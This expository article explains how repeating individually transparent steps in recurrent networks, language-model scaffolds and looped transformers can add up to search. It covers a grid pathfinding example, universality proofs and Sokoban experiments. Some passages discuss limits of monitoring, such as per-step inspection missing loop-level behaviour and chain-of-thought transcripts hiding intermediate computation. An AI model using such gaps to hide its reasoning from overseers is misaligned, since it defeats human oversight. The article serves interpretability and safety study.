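# Search that arises from repeating individually transparent steps

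## Steps, loops and search: the terms and a worked example

Many AI systems work by repeating a step. A recurrent neural network applies the same layers to its own earlier output. A program sends a language model one request after another and puts each answer into the next request. An agent built on a language model runs a command, reads the result and runs another. A person may be able to correctly describe what any one step does, yet the steps together can amount to a search for a way to reach some goal. Researchers in AI safety and in interpretability (the study of the inner workings of neural networks) care about this because the natural way to check a system is to examine its parts, which can miss what those parts do over many rounds.

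A *step* is one application of a fixed procedure that reads a state and writes a new one. A *loop* repeats the step, each time on the state the previous repetition produced, until a *stopping rule* ends it. If f is the procedure and s₀ the initial state, the loop computes s₁ = f(s₀), then s₂ = f(s₁), and so on. *Carried state* is whatever passes from one repetition to the next. It may consist of activations (the numbers inside a neural network as it runs), text in a language model's context window (the input to a single call), files, or the outside world.

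A step is *transparent* if a competent person, after inspecting it, can state its input-output behaviour correctly. A readable log of one model call is not enough, because it shows only one input and its output, and a reader may have no idea what the call would return for a slightly different text. *Per-step inspection* means judging a system by examining its steps one at a time, without modelling what happens when they repeat. It is liable to miss a *loop-level property*, which is a property of the whole run but not of any single step, such as whether the loop ends.

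### Three kinds of loop

In a recurrent network, the step is a *tick*, one repetition of the network's internal computation, and the network may run several ticks before each action. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that runs its three layers three times before every move in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The carried state is a set of activations that nobody wrote for a reader, so a tick becomes transparent only once someone has worked out what the activations represent. The stopping rule is often a fixed number of ticks. Language models that apply the same block of layers several times before they output a token (a word or piece of a word) have the same structure.

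The repetition can also happen outside the network, in a *scaffold*, which is ordinary program code that calls a language model repeatedly and passes results from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* calls this software a "harness" and counts the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails among its parts. A simple scaffold asks for a draft, then a criticism of it, then a revision. A more elaborate one runs a tree search. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), for example, model calls supply partial lines of reasoning and a search procedure organises them. Many such loops contain an *evaluator* that scores candidates. It may be a test suite, a reward model (a network that outputs ratings) or a language model acting as judge. Most of the carried state is text that anyone can read, and the code that picks among candidates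 is usually short.

Tool use lets the loop act outside the model. Willison (2025) reports that Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop". OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The program turns the user's request into a prompt and queries the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns an ordinary message and control goes back to the user. The conversation carries state between steps, since each new prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls. The machine also carries state, because tool calls edit files, and OpenAI notes that those edits are in many cases the agent's primary output. A reviewer who reads only the messages therefore misses the state on the machine, which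 other people or programs can change between steps. Engineers at Anthropic observe that an agent in a loop keeps generating data that could be relevant to the next call, so something has to determine what that call will contain.

### Plans, search and optimisation

A *plan* is a sequence of future actions that a system represents before it takes them. In classical planning, the branch of AI that grew out of the 1971 STRIPS system, the sequence must also lead from the initial state to a goal state, as *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* explains. Taufeeque and colleagues drop this requirement. Their looser definition suits a trained network, whose plans may be bad.

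Their definition of *search* is stricter. A search generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The plans may be partial and the evaluation may rest on rules of thumb, but the system must represent the competing plans explicitly and select among them. A system can therefore plan without searching, for instance by improving a single plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that shaped much of this discussion, emphasises explicit representation of the objective instead of the plans. It describes an optimiser as a system that searches internally for plans or outputs that score high on an explicitly represented objective (quoted in NicholasKees and janus, 2022, *Searching for Search*).

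A much broader definition ignores the inside of the system. *The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, calls a physical system an optimising system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) into a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from the estimate 1.0 and repeatedly shifts the estimate a little against the slope of (x² − 2)², stopping when the slope is almost zero. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, later repetitions bring it back towards the square root of two. The program fits the definition, but its basin is smaller than Flint's, which includes every number the variable can hold. A negative estimate leads to minus the square root of two, and at exactly 0 the slope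 is zero, so the program halts with a wrong answer.

A definition this broad includes too much. It covers a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, as Flint accepts. *Defining optimization* points out that most attempted definitions will count any system with an attractor, although people are interested in optimisation because it is in some way unusual or impressive. NicholasKees and janus add the example of an image classifier, which narrows a vast range of pictures to a single label without doing anything that most people would worry about. Defining search has also proved difficult. *Searching for Searching for Search* works through several search algorithms, arrives at a definition broad enough to cover them all, and concludes that it is useless for finding search in a neural network.

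From here on, *search* has the strict sense of Taufeeque and colleagues, and *optimisation* the broad sense of Flint. An experimenter can show optimisation by disturbing a system from outside and watching where it ends up, but showing search requires finding the competing plans inside the system or the code that handles them.

### A worked example

The example is a grid of three rows and four columns, with walls at row 2, columns 2 and 3. The ten open squares form a ring around the wall. The start is at row 1, column 3, and the goal is across the wall at row 3, column 3. A traveller can reach the goal in four moves by first going right, or in six by first going left and following the ring around.

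Each square has a label (wall, open or goal) and each open square also has a number. The goal holds 0 and every other open square begins at infinity. At each tick all the squares change at once by the same rule:

*new number = 1 + the smallest number among the neighbouring squares; the goal stays at 0.*

Neighbours are the open squares directly above, below, left and right. The rule doesn't specify a route or refer to the start, and a ten-year-old could carry it out with a pencil.

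After the first tick the squares on either side of the goal hold 1. At tick 2 the number 2 appears at row 3, column 1 and at row 2, column 4. Tick 3 puts a 3 at row 2, column 1 and another at row 1, column 4, next to the start. The start receives 4 at tick 4, as does the top left corner, and at tick 5 the last open square, between those two, receives 5. Further ticks change nothing. The grid has reached a *fixed point*, a state that another repetition of the step leaves as it is:

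| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 (start) | 3 |
| Row 2 | 3 | wall | wall | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (goal) | 1 |

A traveller who always moves to the lowest neighbour now leaves the start to the right and passes through 3, 2 and 1 to the goal. Every number is a distance to the goal, because after t ticks each square within t moves of the goal holds its exact distance and all others hold infinity. Computer scientists call this kind of statement a loop invariant.

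If row 2, column 4 is now walled off and the process begins again from infinity, the numbers can reach the start only from the left. The start stays at infinity through tick 5 and receives 6 at tick 6. The last square to fill, at row 1, column 4, receives 7.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 (start) | 7 |
| Row 2 | 3 | wall | wall | wall |
| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (goal) | 1 |

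The rule is the same, but the traveller now moves left first, away from the short route that used to exist, and the trip takes six moves. Someone who saw only the two trips might well say that the system had noticed an obstacle and planned around it.

In *The Bellman-Ford Algorithm and "Distributed Bellman-Ford"*, Walden traces one version of the rule to a 1957 paper by Moore, whose instructions were to write 0 on the source, 1 on its neighbours, 2 on theirs, and so on. Walden was on the team that built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which began routing traffic by a related procedure in 1969. Roughly every two thirds of a second, each machine received its neighbours' numbers, added the link's weight, kept the smallest total for each destination and sent the results on. No machine held a map of the network, but the routes still adapted when links failed, as long as changes came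 more slowly than the numbers could spread.

Miller, Bianchi and Dörfler (2025), in *Convergence and Robustness Bounds for Distributed Asynchronous Shortest-Path*, study the rule in its general form, with any positive length in place of the 1, under the name Adaptive Bellman–Ford. It differs from the ordinary distributed Bellman–Ford rule only in leaving a square's own previous number out of the minimum. On a run that starts from infinity, the two rules write identical numbers at every tick. They differ when the new wall goes up in a grid that has already settled. Under the adaptive rule, the start climbs from 4 to 6 within two ticks, and one tick later the whole grid is correct. Under the ordinary rule, a number can never rise, so the start keeps its 4, its right-hand neighbour keeps its 3, and the traveller walks into a dead end from then on. Both rules are transparent, but whether a rule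 recovers from a change is a loop-level property, and testing only runs that start from infinity would not reveal the difference.

For the adaptive rule, convergence from any starting numbers depends on every square having some path to the goal. If someone also walls off row 2, column 1 in the settled grid, the top row is cut off from the goal. Its four numbers are then updated only from one another and climb without limit, and a traveller who follows them wanders about the top row as if the goal were still reachable.

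In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) hand-coded a procedure comparable to this example as a neural network. It has one convolutional layer, in which each cell's new value depends only on nearby cells, and the layer is applied to a maze over and over. In their version, a "flood" spreads from the source and from the target at the same time, and each cell counts the ticks since the flood reached it. When the two floods meet, a further set of local rules traces the shortest path back through the counts. Because they designed the weights themselves, they could say what every channel meant, whereas the meaning of the channels in a trained network has to be discovered after training.

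### Where the aim can sit

The traveller reaches the goal by a short route, so the system as a whole has an aim in at least the broad sense. The step's rule can contain part of that aim. The "1 +" adds the same amount for every square, so the traveller takes the route with the fewest moves. If the rule added 5 instead of 1 for row 2, column 4, the right-hand route would total 8 and the left-hand route 6, and the traveller would go left although no wall blocks the right-hand route. The ARPANET programmers made this kind of choice. According to Walden, their algorithm kept two measures of distance. One added 1 per node and was used to find out which machines were reachable, and the other added the length of the queue on each link and was used to pick the routes. An aim contained in the rule is the easiest kind to find by reading the step, at least when the step is as short as this one.

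The destination is stored in the carried state, so reading the rule more closely would not reveal where the traveller is heading. If the 0 and its goal label move to the top left corner, the same rule directs the traveller there. The start receives 2 at tick 2, and the traveller goes left. The label matters more than the number. If a 0 replaces the 4 in the top left corner of the settled grid but the label doesn't move, false low numbers spread from that corner for a few ticks. By the fourth tick, the rule has erased them and restored the old distances. Some of the carried state therefore sets the goal, and some is working material that the loop will repair. *The ground of optimization* calls a system retargetable if a very small change gives it a new target while it goes on optimising. The grid meets this definition, but the ball in the valley does not. NicholasKees and janus argue that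 a general-purpose search would have to take its target as an input in this way, as the pathfinding algorithm A* takes a coordinate. In a tool-using agent, the target is in the prompt or in a file that the agent reads along the way.

The remaining place is the selection and stopping rule around the step. The ticks only fill in numbers, and a separate instruction, "move to the lowest neighbour", takes the traveller to the goal. If the instruction were instead "move to the highest neighbour, and stop when none is higher", the same settled numbers would lead to the square marked 5, the farthest from the goal on the board. An inspector who watched every tick of both runs would find them identical. The stopping rule also affects the result. If the loop always ends after four ticks, the open grid yields a route but the blocked one doesn't, because the start and its neighbours all still hold infinity.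 The system then behaves as though goals more than five moves away did not exist. In a scaffold, the evaluator and the code that decides which draft to keep do the selecting. Every model call in such a loop may be an honest attempt at the task while the selection among the results favours something else.

These places are easy to tell apart in the grid because a person designed it that way, but not every system divides so clearly. In Flint's example, a tree grows toward a certain kind of shape, yet we can't tell which part of it does the optimising and which part is optimised. For search that a network has learned in training, NicholasKees and janus concede that nobody yet knows what form the target would take or how it would connect to the rest of the computation.

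### Whether the grid meets the strict definition

The grid searches in the ordinary sense of the word. Its numbers spread outward from the goal one layer at a time, which is breadth-first search, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists this among the basic planning methods. The grid is also an optimising system in Flint's sense, provided that the goal stays within reach, as the erased 0 and the recovery from the new wall show.

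The strict definition is harder to satisfy, because the carried state holds one number per square and no routes. In the settled open grid, the start has a neighbour with 5 on its left and one with 3 on its right, so the two possible first moves have explicit values, and the traveller selects the better one. Taufeeque and colleagues allow partial plans, and a first move together with an estimate of the remaining distance is a partial plan, so on that reading the example meets the definition. It would fail a test that required whole routes side by side. The 5 does not stand specifically for the six-move route, because the square that holds it has a 4 on both sides. It fits the long way round and also fits a step left, a step back, and then the short way.

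One objection to calling this search is that, if comparing two neighbours is enough, a thermostat searches too, over the options "up" and "down". *Searching for Searching for Search* raises this reading to show how the line between search and simple control blurs. The search here depends on repetition, even though each step already contains the comparison, because earlier ticks turn the quantities compared into route lengths. At tick 1, the start takes the smaller of two infinities, which evaluates no plan. By tick 6, the same operation on the same two neighbours compares a route of four moves with one of six.

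## What proofs establish about loops over simple steps

### One check inside one search

The grid solves a small problem by repeating a small rule. Logicians have known since the 1940s that the same arrangement is enough for any computation at all. Kleene, in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers*, a paper of 1943, gave what is now known as the normal form theorem. It says that every function a program can compute has the form of a simple check, which always finishes, inside a single open-ended search. In symbols, for every computable function f there is a number e such that

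*f(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y)).*

Here e is the code number of a program for f, x is the input, and y is the code number of a possible transcript of a run. T checks whether y encodes a complete run of program e on input x, meaning that the transcript begins in the right state, each line follows from the one before by one step of the program, and the last line is a halting state. The operator μ tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes this check, and U extracts the result from that transcript. If the program never halts on x, no number passes and the search never ends.

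T and U are the same for every function f. Both are *primitive recursive*, which roughly means that a program can compute them using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before each loop begins. Only the search over y has no number of rounds fixed in advance.

That search is too slow to be practical. *Kleene Normal Form*, a set of lecture notes from York University, encodes a list of numbers as a product of successive primes, each raised to one more than the matching entry. If a program counts down from 3 and leaves the transcript 3, 2, 1, 0, the code is 2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7, or 75,600. The search must reject every smaller number before reaching it.

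The step in this loop is "test y, and if the test fails, add 1". A person can understand it completely without learning anything about f, because the program is in e, which the step receives as input. Similarly, the grid's destination was in the carried state.

The theorem concerns only which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so it does not show that every program works by searching. For example, a program that adds two numbers can be rewritten as a search in Kleene's form, even though the original program does not search.

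### Token-by-token decoding as a Lag system

Kleene's loop is a mathematical device that nobody would run in practice. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini proved a comparable result for a loop much closer to everyday use, in which a language model produces one token after another.

The proof uses *Lag systems*, which Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules, each of which pairs a short pattern with an output. At every iteration, the system finds the rule whose pattern matches the front of the string, adds that rule's output to the back, and deletes the first symbol. It stops when it produces a halting symbol or no rule matches.

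A language model that always gives the same output for the same input is a system of this kind. If its context window holds N tokens, its behavior can be written as a list of rules, one for each possible sequence of N tokens, with the model's response as the output. The list would be extremely long, but finite. To handle text longer than the window, Schuurmans and colleagues use a version of decoding in which the window starts at the front of the text and moves forward one place at a time, while each new output is added to the end of the text. When the text fits in the window, this is the same as ordinary decoding.

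This equivalence shows only that language models are no more powerful than Lag systems. The proof that they are equally powerful uses a small Lag system that can compute anything computable, and a language model that follows its rules. It starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine's head moves along a tape of cells, and a finite table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, given the current state and the symbol under the head. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other whose description is on its tape. The proof uses one by Neary and Woods that has 15 states and two tape symbols.

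The translation produces 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and each rule reads just two symbols. A symbol contains a tape entry (0, 1 or the end marker #), a machine state if the head is on that cell, and sometimes a signal used for moving the head. For example, when the machine is in state C and reads 0, it leaves the 0, moves left and enters state G. Write 0C for a cell that contains 0 and has the head on it in state C, and let a small g mean that state G is about to pass to the left. Three of the rules that carry out the move are then:

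- 0C 1 → 0g
- 1 0g → 1G
- 0g 1 → 0

In this example, the tape is 1 1 0 1 and the head is on the third cell. When none of the three rules applies, another rule moves the front symbol to the back unchanged, so the string rotates.

| Iterations done | String |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0C 1 # |
| 2 | 0C 1 # 1 1 |
| 3 | 1 # 1 1 0g |
| 6 | 1 0g 1 # 1 |
| 7 | 0g 1 # 1 1G |
| 8 | 1 # 1 1G 0 |
| 10 | 1 1G 0 1 # |

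After ten iterations the tape is back in order and the head is one cell to the left. A move to the right is much harder, because a rule rewrites the first of the two symbols it reads, so a cell can respond only to its right-hand neighbour. The solution is to send signals around the wheel. A fast pulse circles the wheel repeatedly, and a slow marker advances one place per circuit. When the marker arrives just to the right of the old head position, a last pulse fixes the head there. On a string of n symbols this takes n(n − 1)² + 3n iterations, against 2n for a move to the left, or 95 instead of 10 in the example above. No single rule moves the head to the right; the move results from repeatedly applying a few dozen kinds of local rewriting.

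### What the Gemini check covered

The last part of the proof is an experiment. Schuurmans and colleagues put the full rule set into a system prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001, a publicly released Google model, and wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens. They then gave the model each rule's two-symbol pattern, and it returned the right output in all 2,027 cases. Since the loop never presents any other pattern, they concluded that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

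The conclusion assumes that the temperature is zero and the random seeds are fixed, so that the output depends only on the prompt. It also assumes that the string can grow without limit, and that a program outside the model stores it, cuts off the next two symbols and puts the rules in front of them for each call. Schuurmans and colleagues say this needs no computational mechanism beyond their extended form of decoding. That is fair in that the outside program never interprets the symbols, but the program is still a scaffold.

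The model must also be able to return two symbols instead of one. Sixteen of the rules do this, including #B 1 → 0B #, which adds a blank cell when the head reaches the end of the tape. If every rule returned a single symbol, the string would stay the same length, and the system could simulate only machines that never leave the cells of their input.

The result shows little about Gemini, which only has to look up a pair in a list. The same construction also shows that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under this form of decoding. Such a model is a table of short token sequences, and nobody would say it reasons. The computational power comes from the repetition and the growing string.

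An earlier version relied more on the scaffold. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, another Google model, to an external memory. Each prompt described one state of the same universal machine. The model evaluated a single if-then condition and returned a line that named the next prompt, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Parsers built on regular expressions (patterns for matching text) then extracted the assignments from that line, wrote the symbol to memory and moved the head. Schuurmans had to check only 29 cases. He restricted the parsers to finite-state operations so that universality could not come from them alone, but the 2024 paper still counts their role as a weakness.

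He also reported that some models failed, that the prompts took a lot of work, and that he could not get reliable answers to if-then-else conditions. A loop of this kind works only if the model gets every step right, not just most of them.

The Gemini result is an unusually clear example of the limits of per-step inspection. The inspectors tested every input the step can receive, so the step is fully transparent. They still could not tell from these tests what the loop would compute, because that depends on its starting string.

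### What one pass through a transformer cannot do

The Lag system hardly uses the model's own abilities. A separate group of proofs concerns what repetition adds to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers regardless of the input's length, and each pass yields one token. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions and updates its own activations.

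This fixed depth limits what a single pass can compute. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) summarises earlier work placing such transformers in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, where a gate may count how many of its inputs are on. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes some tasks that sound easy, such as tracking five objects through a long series of swaps. It also excludes *reachability*, which means deciding whether a network of points and links contains a path from one given point to another. The grid that always stopped after four ticks failed on distant goals in a similar way. A fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input, so making it wider doesn't help much.

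Chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate text and reads it back, is one way around the limit. But if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model remains in TC⁰, because a wide, shallow circuit can examine every possible transcript at once. With two possible tokens per step, for example, ten steps on an input of 1,024 tokens allow only 1,024 different transcripts. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, use this counting argument in one of their proofs.

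Longer chains increase what a transformer can compute. Xu and Sato cite a result by Li and colleagues that T steps correspond to a circuit with about T gates, each of which can do as much as a constant-depth circuit. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the text.

The other way around the limit is to repeat layers before producing a token. Merrill and Sabharwal study *looped transformers*, which have some initial layers, a block that runs with the same weights as many times as the input requires, and some final layers. They prove that for both excluded tasks, the number of loops only needs to grow logarithmically with input length.

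### Reachability by doubling

Their transformer for reachability has 17 initial layers, a block of two repeated layers and one final layer. For a graph with n points, it runs the block log₂ n times, rounded up. The input is a table with n² entries that shows which pairs of points have a direct link, followed by n³ blank padding tokens that serve as working space.

Let B₀(i, j) be true if i and j are the same point or if a link runs from i to j. Each loop then computes two things:

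*C(i, k, j) is true if B(i, k) and B(k, j) are both true;*

*the new B(i, j) is true if C(i, k, j) is true for at least one k.*

In the first of the two repeated layers, the padding position reserved for (i, k, j) looks up the two entries it needs and combines them. In the second, the position for (i, j) attends equally to all the positions (i, k, j), so the average is above zero if any midpoint k works.

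The loop invariant is that after ℓ loops, B(i, j) is true exactly when a path of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j. It holds at the start, when B(i, j) covers paths of at most one link. Each loop preserves it because any path of at most 2^(ℓ+1) links splits into two paths of at most 2^ℓ links, and two such paths join into one where the first ends and the second begins. A shortest path never visits a point twice, so among n points it has at most n − 1 links, and log₂ n loops are enough.

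The grid with the extra wall is a good test case because its nine open squares form a corridor. If we number them from the dead end at row 1, column 4, the start is square 2 and the goal is square 8.

| Loops done | Longest path covered | Squares known to connect with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 to 9 |

The third loop reaches the goal, and squares 4, 5 and 6 all work as midpoints. The original grid rule needed six ticks because its numbers advanced one square at a time. In a corridor of 1,000 squares, the construction needs 10 loops, while the grid rule can need up to 999 ticks. But the construction takes more space, using a billion padding tokens for 1,000 squares, while the grid stores one number per square.

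This loop tests every possible midpoint for every pair but records only whether some midpoint worked, so its result shows that a route exists without showing what the route is. By the strict definition, it evaluates candidates but selects none, even though it resembles a large search. A version that stored a successful midpoint for each pair could reconstruct a route.

A cleverer transformer probably could not manage with many fewer layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that the depth must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the graph's diameter if the transformer is not too wide and a conjecture about parallel computing is true. The proof relies on the difficulty of telling one large ring from two rings half the size. Every point has two neighbours in both cases, so nothing nearby distinguishes them. The conjecture is that a group of computers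 with limited memory needs a logarithmic number of rounds of communication to tell the two cases apart.

The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary transformer without loops, which can contain the repeated layers as separate copies. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers would be enough for graphs of 128 points, and 80 layers for graphs of 2.1 billion. These figures cover only depth, and even a graph of 128 points would also need about two million padding tokens.

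*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) extends the logarithmic result to context-free languages, which include nested structures such as matched brackets. The extended result also requires a lot of padding, though less for unambiguous grammars. In the paper's experiments, looping and padding helped only modestly.

### Chain of thought follows size, looping follows depth

Chain of thought and looped transformers both repeat a fixed network, but they suit different computations. Xu and Sato represent a computation as a graph in which each node applies a small function to the results of earlier nodes. The graph's *size* is its number of nodes, and its *depth* is the length of the longest chain in which each node uses the result of the one before. They prove that chain of thought can carry out the computation in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, while a looped transformer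 needs a number of loops proportional to its depth.

Eight digits can be summed modulo 10 by adding them in pairs, which takes four additions, then two, then one. A chain of thought writes down the seven results one after another. A looped transformer can do all the additions in a round at once, so three rounds are enough. If each operation depended on the previous one and no shortcut existed, size (the number of operations) and depth (the number of rounds) would be nearly equal, and looping would save no steps.

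Looping also needs more assumptions. Chain of thought gains a token of memory at each step, but the looped transformer in this proof must fit its intermediate results into a space proportional to the input. Xu and Sato show that chain of thought has the advantage in certain approximate counting and sampling problems, because it can choose its tokens at random while the looped model is deterministic.

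A transformer can combine looping with chain-of-thought by running several loops for each token it writes. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct transformers that simulate a Turing machine this way. If the block runs L times per token, each token covers L steps of the simulation, and both the number of tokens and the context window shrink by a factor of L. A simulation of 12,000 steps would produce 12,000 tokens without looping and 1,000 with L = 12. The construction limits how large L may be relative to the machine's memory. It also assumes that the right values are already in the model's cache when generation begins, and does not count the work of putting them there.

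This matters to anyone monitoring the text, because the computation is the same at every setting of L, but the transcript shows only every L-th state. Zhou and Lu suggest that the length of a real model's chain of thought may therefore be a poor measure of how much serial computation it performs. They label this a conjecture and offer no experiments to support it. Even at L = 1, the transcript would not be easy to read, because the tokens in their proof are codes for machine states.

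### Rice's theorem and the purpose of a loop

If a loop can compute anything, two classical results limit any method for determining from the step what the loop is for. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input, and no program can do this correctly in every case. *Rice's theorem* generalises this to any property of the function that a program computes, except properties that all programs share or that none have. *Kleene Normal Form* derives Rice's theorem from another of Kleene's theorems.

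No inspection program can always tell whether another program ever prints a certain forbidden sentence. Suppose one could. Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x with its output suppressed, then prints the sentence when p has finished. The new program prints the sentence if and only if p halts on x, so inspecting it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

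All 2,027 rules of the universal Lag system are known, but no program can decide for every starting string whether the loop will halt. This is worse than being unable to tell a step's purpose by reading it. Even someone who knows the step and the full initial state has no general way to predict the outcome except to run the loop, perhaps forever.

Rice's theorem concerns only the function a program computes, so it applies to questions such as whether a loop will ever produce a certain output. A program that searches can compute the same function as one that looks up its answers in a table, so whether a program searches, in the strict sense, depends on how it computes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the question of whether a network contains a search.

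Even for a universal loop, undecidability rules out only a single method that always answers and is always right about every program. A proof about one particular program is still possible, and the invariants for the grid and for reachability are examples. Schuurmans and colleagues prove by induction, taking the rules one at a time, that after each simulated move of their universal loop the string again represents the Turing machine's tape correctly. The same loop thus has some properties that a person can establish from its steps and others that no general method can decide. A checker may also answer "don't know", and a developer may refuse to use any loop for which it does.

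It is also possible to determine whether a loop stops if its memory is limited. Without the sixteen rules that return two symbols, the Lag system's string can never grow. A string of ten symbols then has at most 262¹⁰ possible contents, so the loop must eventually stop or repeat itself, and running it long enough will show which. Real systems have finite memory, and Schuurmans notes that a deterministic language model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. For such systems the obstacle is the number of possible states. 262¹⁰ is about 1.5 × 10²⁴, and a language model's context window allows far more.

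A limit on the number of rounds makes any one run easy to check, because the inspector can carry it out, but it doesn't settle questions about infinitely many inputs. Kleene's check T always finishes, but deciding whether some y passes it is the halting problem. A guarantee for every case therefore needs either a bound on the inputs as well or an argument, such as an invariant, that covers them all.

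### Constructed weights and trained weights

Nearly all of these results are existence proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal specify the attention heads that double the path lengths, and Zhou and Lu do the same for their simulation. Their transformers also use idealised components, such as attention only to the highest-scoring positions, although Zhou and Lu give a version with the usual softmax attention under a specified form of finite precision. The Gemini result involves a trained model, but Schuurmans and colleagues supplied the rules and adjusted the prompt until the model followed them. Their result is not evidence that Gemini runs such a loop without such prompting.

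Schuurmans and colleagues conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They call the conjecture extreme and have not proved it. If it were true, universality would not indicate what a model has learned, because untrained models would be universal too.

The best evidence that training can find the kind of solution the proofs describe comes from an experiment by Merrill and Sabharwal on ordinary transformers without loops. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers to keep track of a series of permutations of five objects, and measured the longest sequence that each depth could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length required about 4.8 more layers. Their constructions need 4 more layers per doubling when each layer has its own weights and 8 when the layers repeat.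 The agreement is close, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the trained networks use the procedure in the proof, and Merrill and Sabharwal ran no comparable experiment on reachability.

Training may also fail to find solutions that exist. Zhou and Lu point out that ordinary language-model training rewards the right next token and gives no direct signal about the states between tokens. They conjecture that this hidden computation could be hard to learn for a model with many loops per token.

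## Behavioural experiments: recurrent networks given more iterations

Merrill and Sabharwal had to train a separate transformer for each depth they tested. With a recurrent network, an experimenter can keep the weights and the input fixed, let the network run for more ticks than usual, and see whether it does better. (Papers on maze-solving networks call these ticks iterations.)

If a network is searching, more iterations should help it, because an unfinished search can then examine more candidates. The benefit should be largest on problems with long solutions. In the blocked grid, for example, the search has found no route after five ticks but has found one after six, with the same rule and map. A network that had only memorised which move goes with which picture would gain nothing from extra iterations.

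A network can also do better with more ticks without searching. It may improve a single draft of its answer a little at each tick, or correct errors that earlier ticks introduced. The extra ticks may also just give information time to cross the board, which can take several ticks in a convolutional network.

### Sokoban with idle steps

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), by Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind, made the test well known. They took what they called a behaviourist approach, asking whether an agent acts like a planner and leaving open how it works inside. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time.

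The main test bed was Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A program generated the levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten board. The agents' test levels did not appear in training, so memorised solutions were of little use.

The network is a DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory has the same layout as the board, with each cell updating from its neighbours. DRC(D, N) stacks D of these layers, each with its own weights, and runs the stack N times before every move. The memory persists from one move to the next. The network also receives a crude summary of the whole board, which carries some information across the board faster than neighbouring cells could pass it on. Nothing in the design simulates the game or builds a search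 tree, and the only training signal was reward for playing well.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels in the basic "unfiltered" set. A ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96%. A value iteration network, whose structure imitates a planning method closely related to the grid's rule, solved only 56%. That low score reflects the design's poor fit to Sokoban more than the value of planning. The same design reached 97% on plain navigation among obstacles, against 99% for the DRC, but Guez and colleagues had to add parts to it before it could play Sokoban at all. High scores also need caution, since the ResNet's result shows that a network can play very well without carrying anything over from one move to the next.

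They also compared repeating layers with stacking them, using three networks that each apply nine layers per move. One layer repeated nine times did worse than DRC(3,3), which runs three layers three times. Nine different layers run once each learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as DRC(3,3), and did better on a harder "medium" set (94% against 91.5%). Good play therefore doesn't require repetition within a move. But all three networks still repeat their computation from move to move, so the comparison doesn't show that a DRC could do without repetition altogether.

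Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The network received the same picture at each step while its memory kept updating, so ten idle steps gave DRC(3,3) thirty more ticks. On medium levels, the DRC networks improved by about 5%. A fully connected LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory has no spatial layout, did not improve, so idling doesn't help every network that has a memory. But the LSTMs were also much weaker players, so this control doesn't show which difference between the networks was responsible.

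The 5% figure is probably not a fair estimate for Sokoban in general, because of how Guez and colleagues built the medium set. They generated new levels and kept those that a small DRC failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory wiped before every move. Memory carried between moves is especially likely to help on these levels.

### Pacing, and the levels that benefit

Taufeeque and colleagues replicated the experiment in 2024 and released their network, which has 1.29 million parameters. Six idle steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond sixteen. They could also use a probe, a simple classifier, to read the network's plan from its activations and predict box movements about 50 steps ahead.

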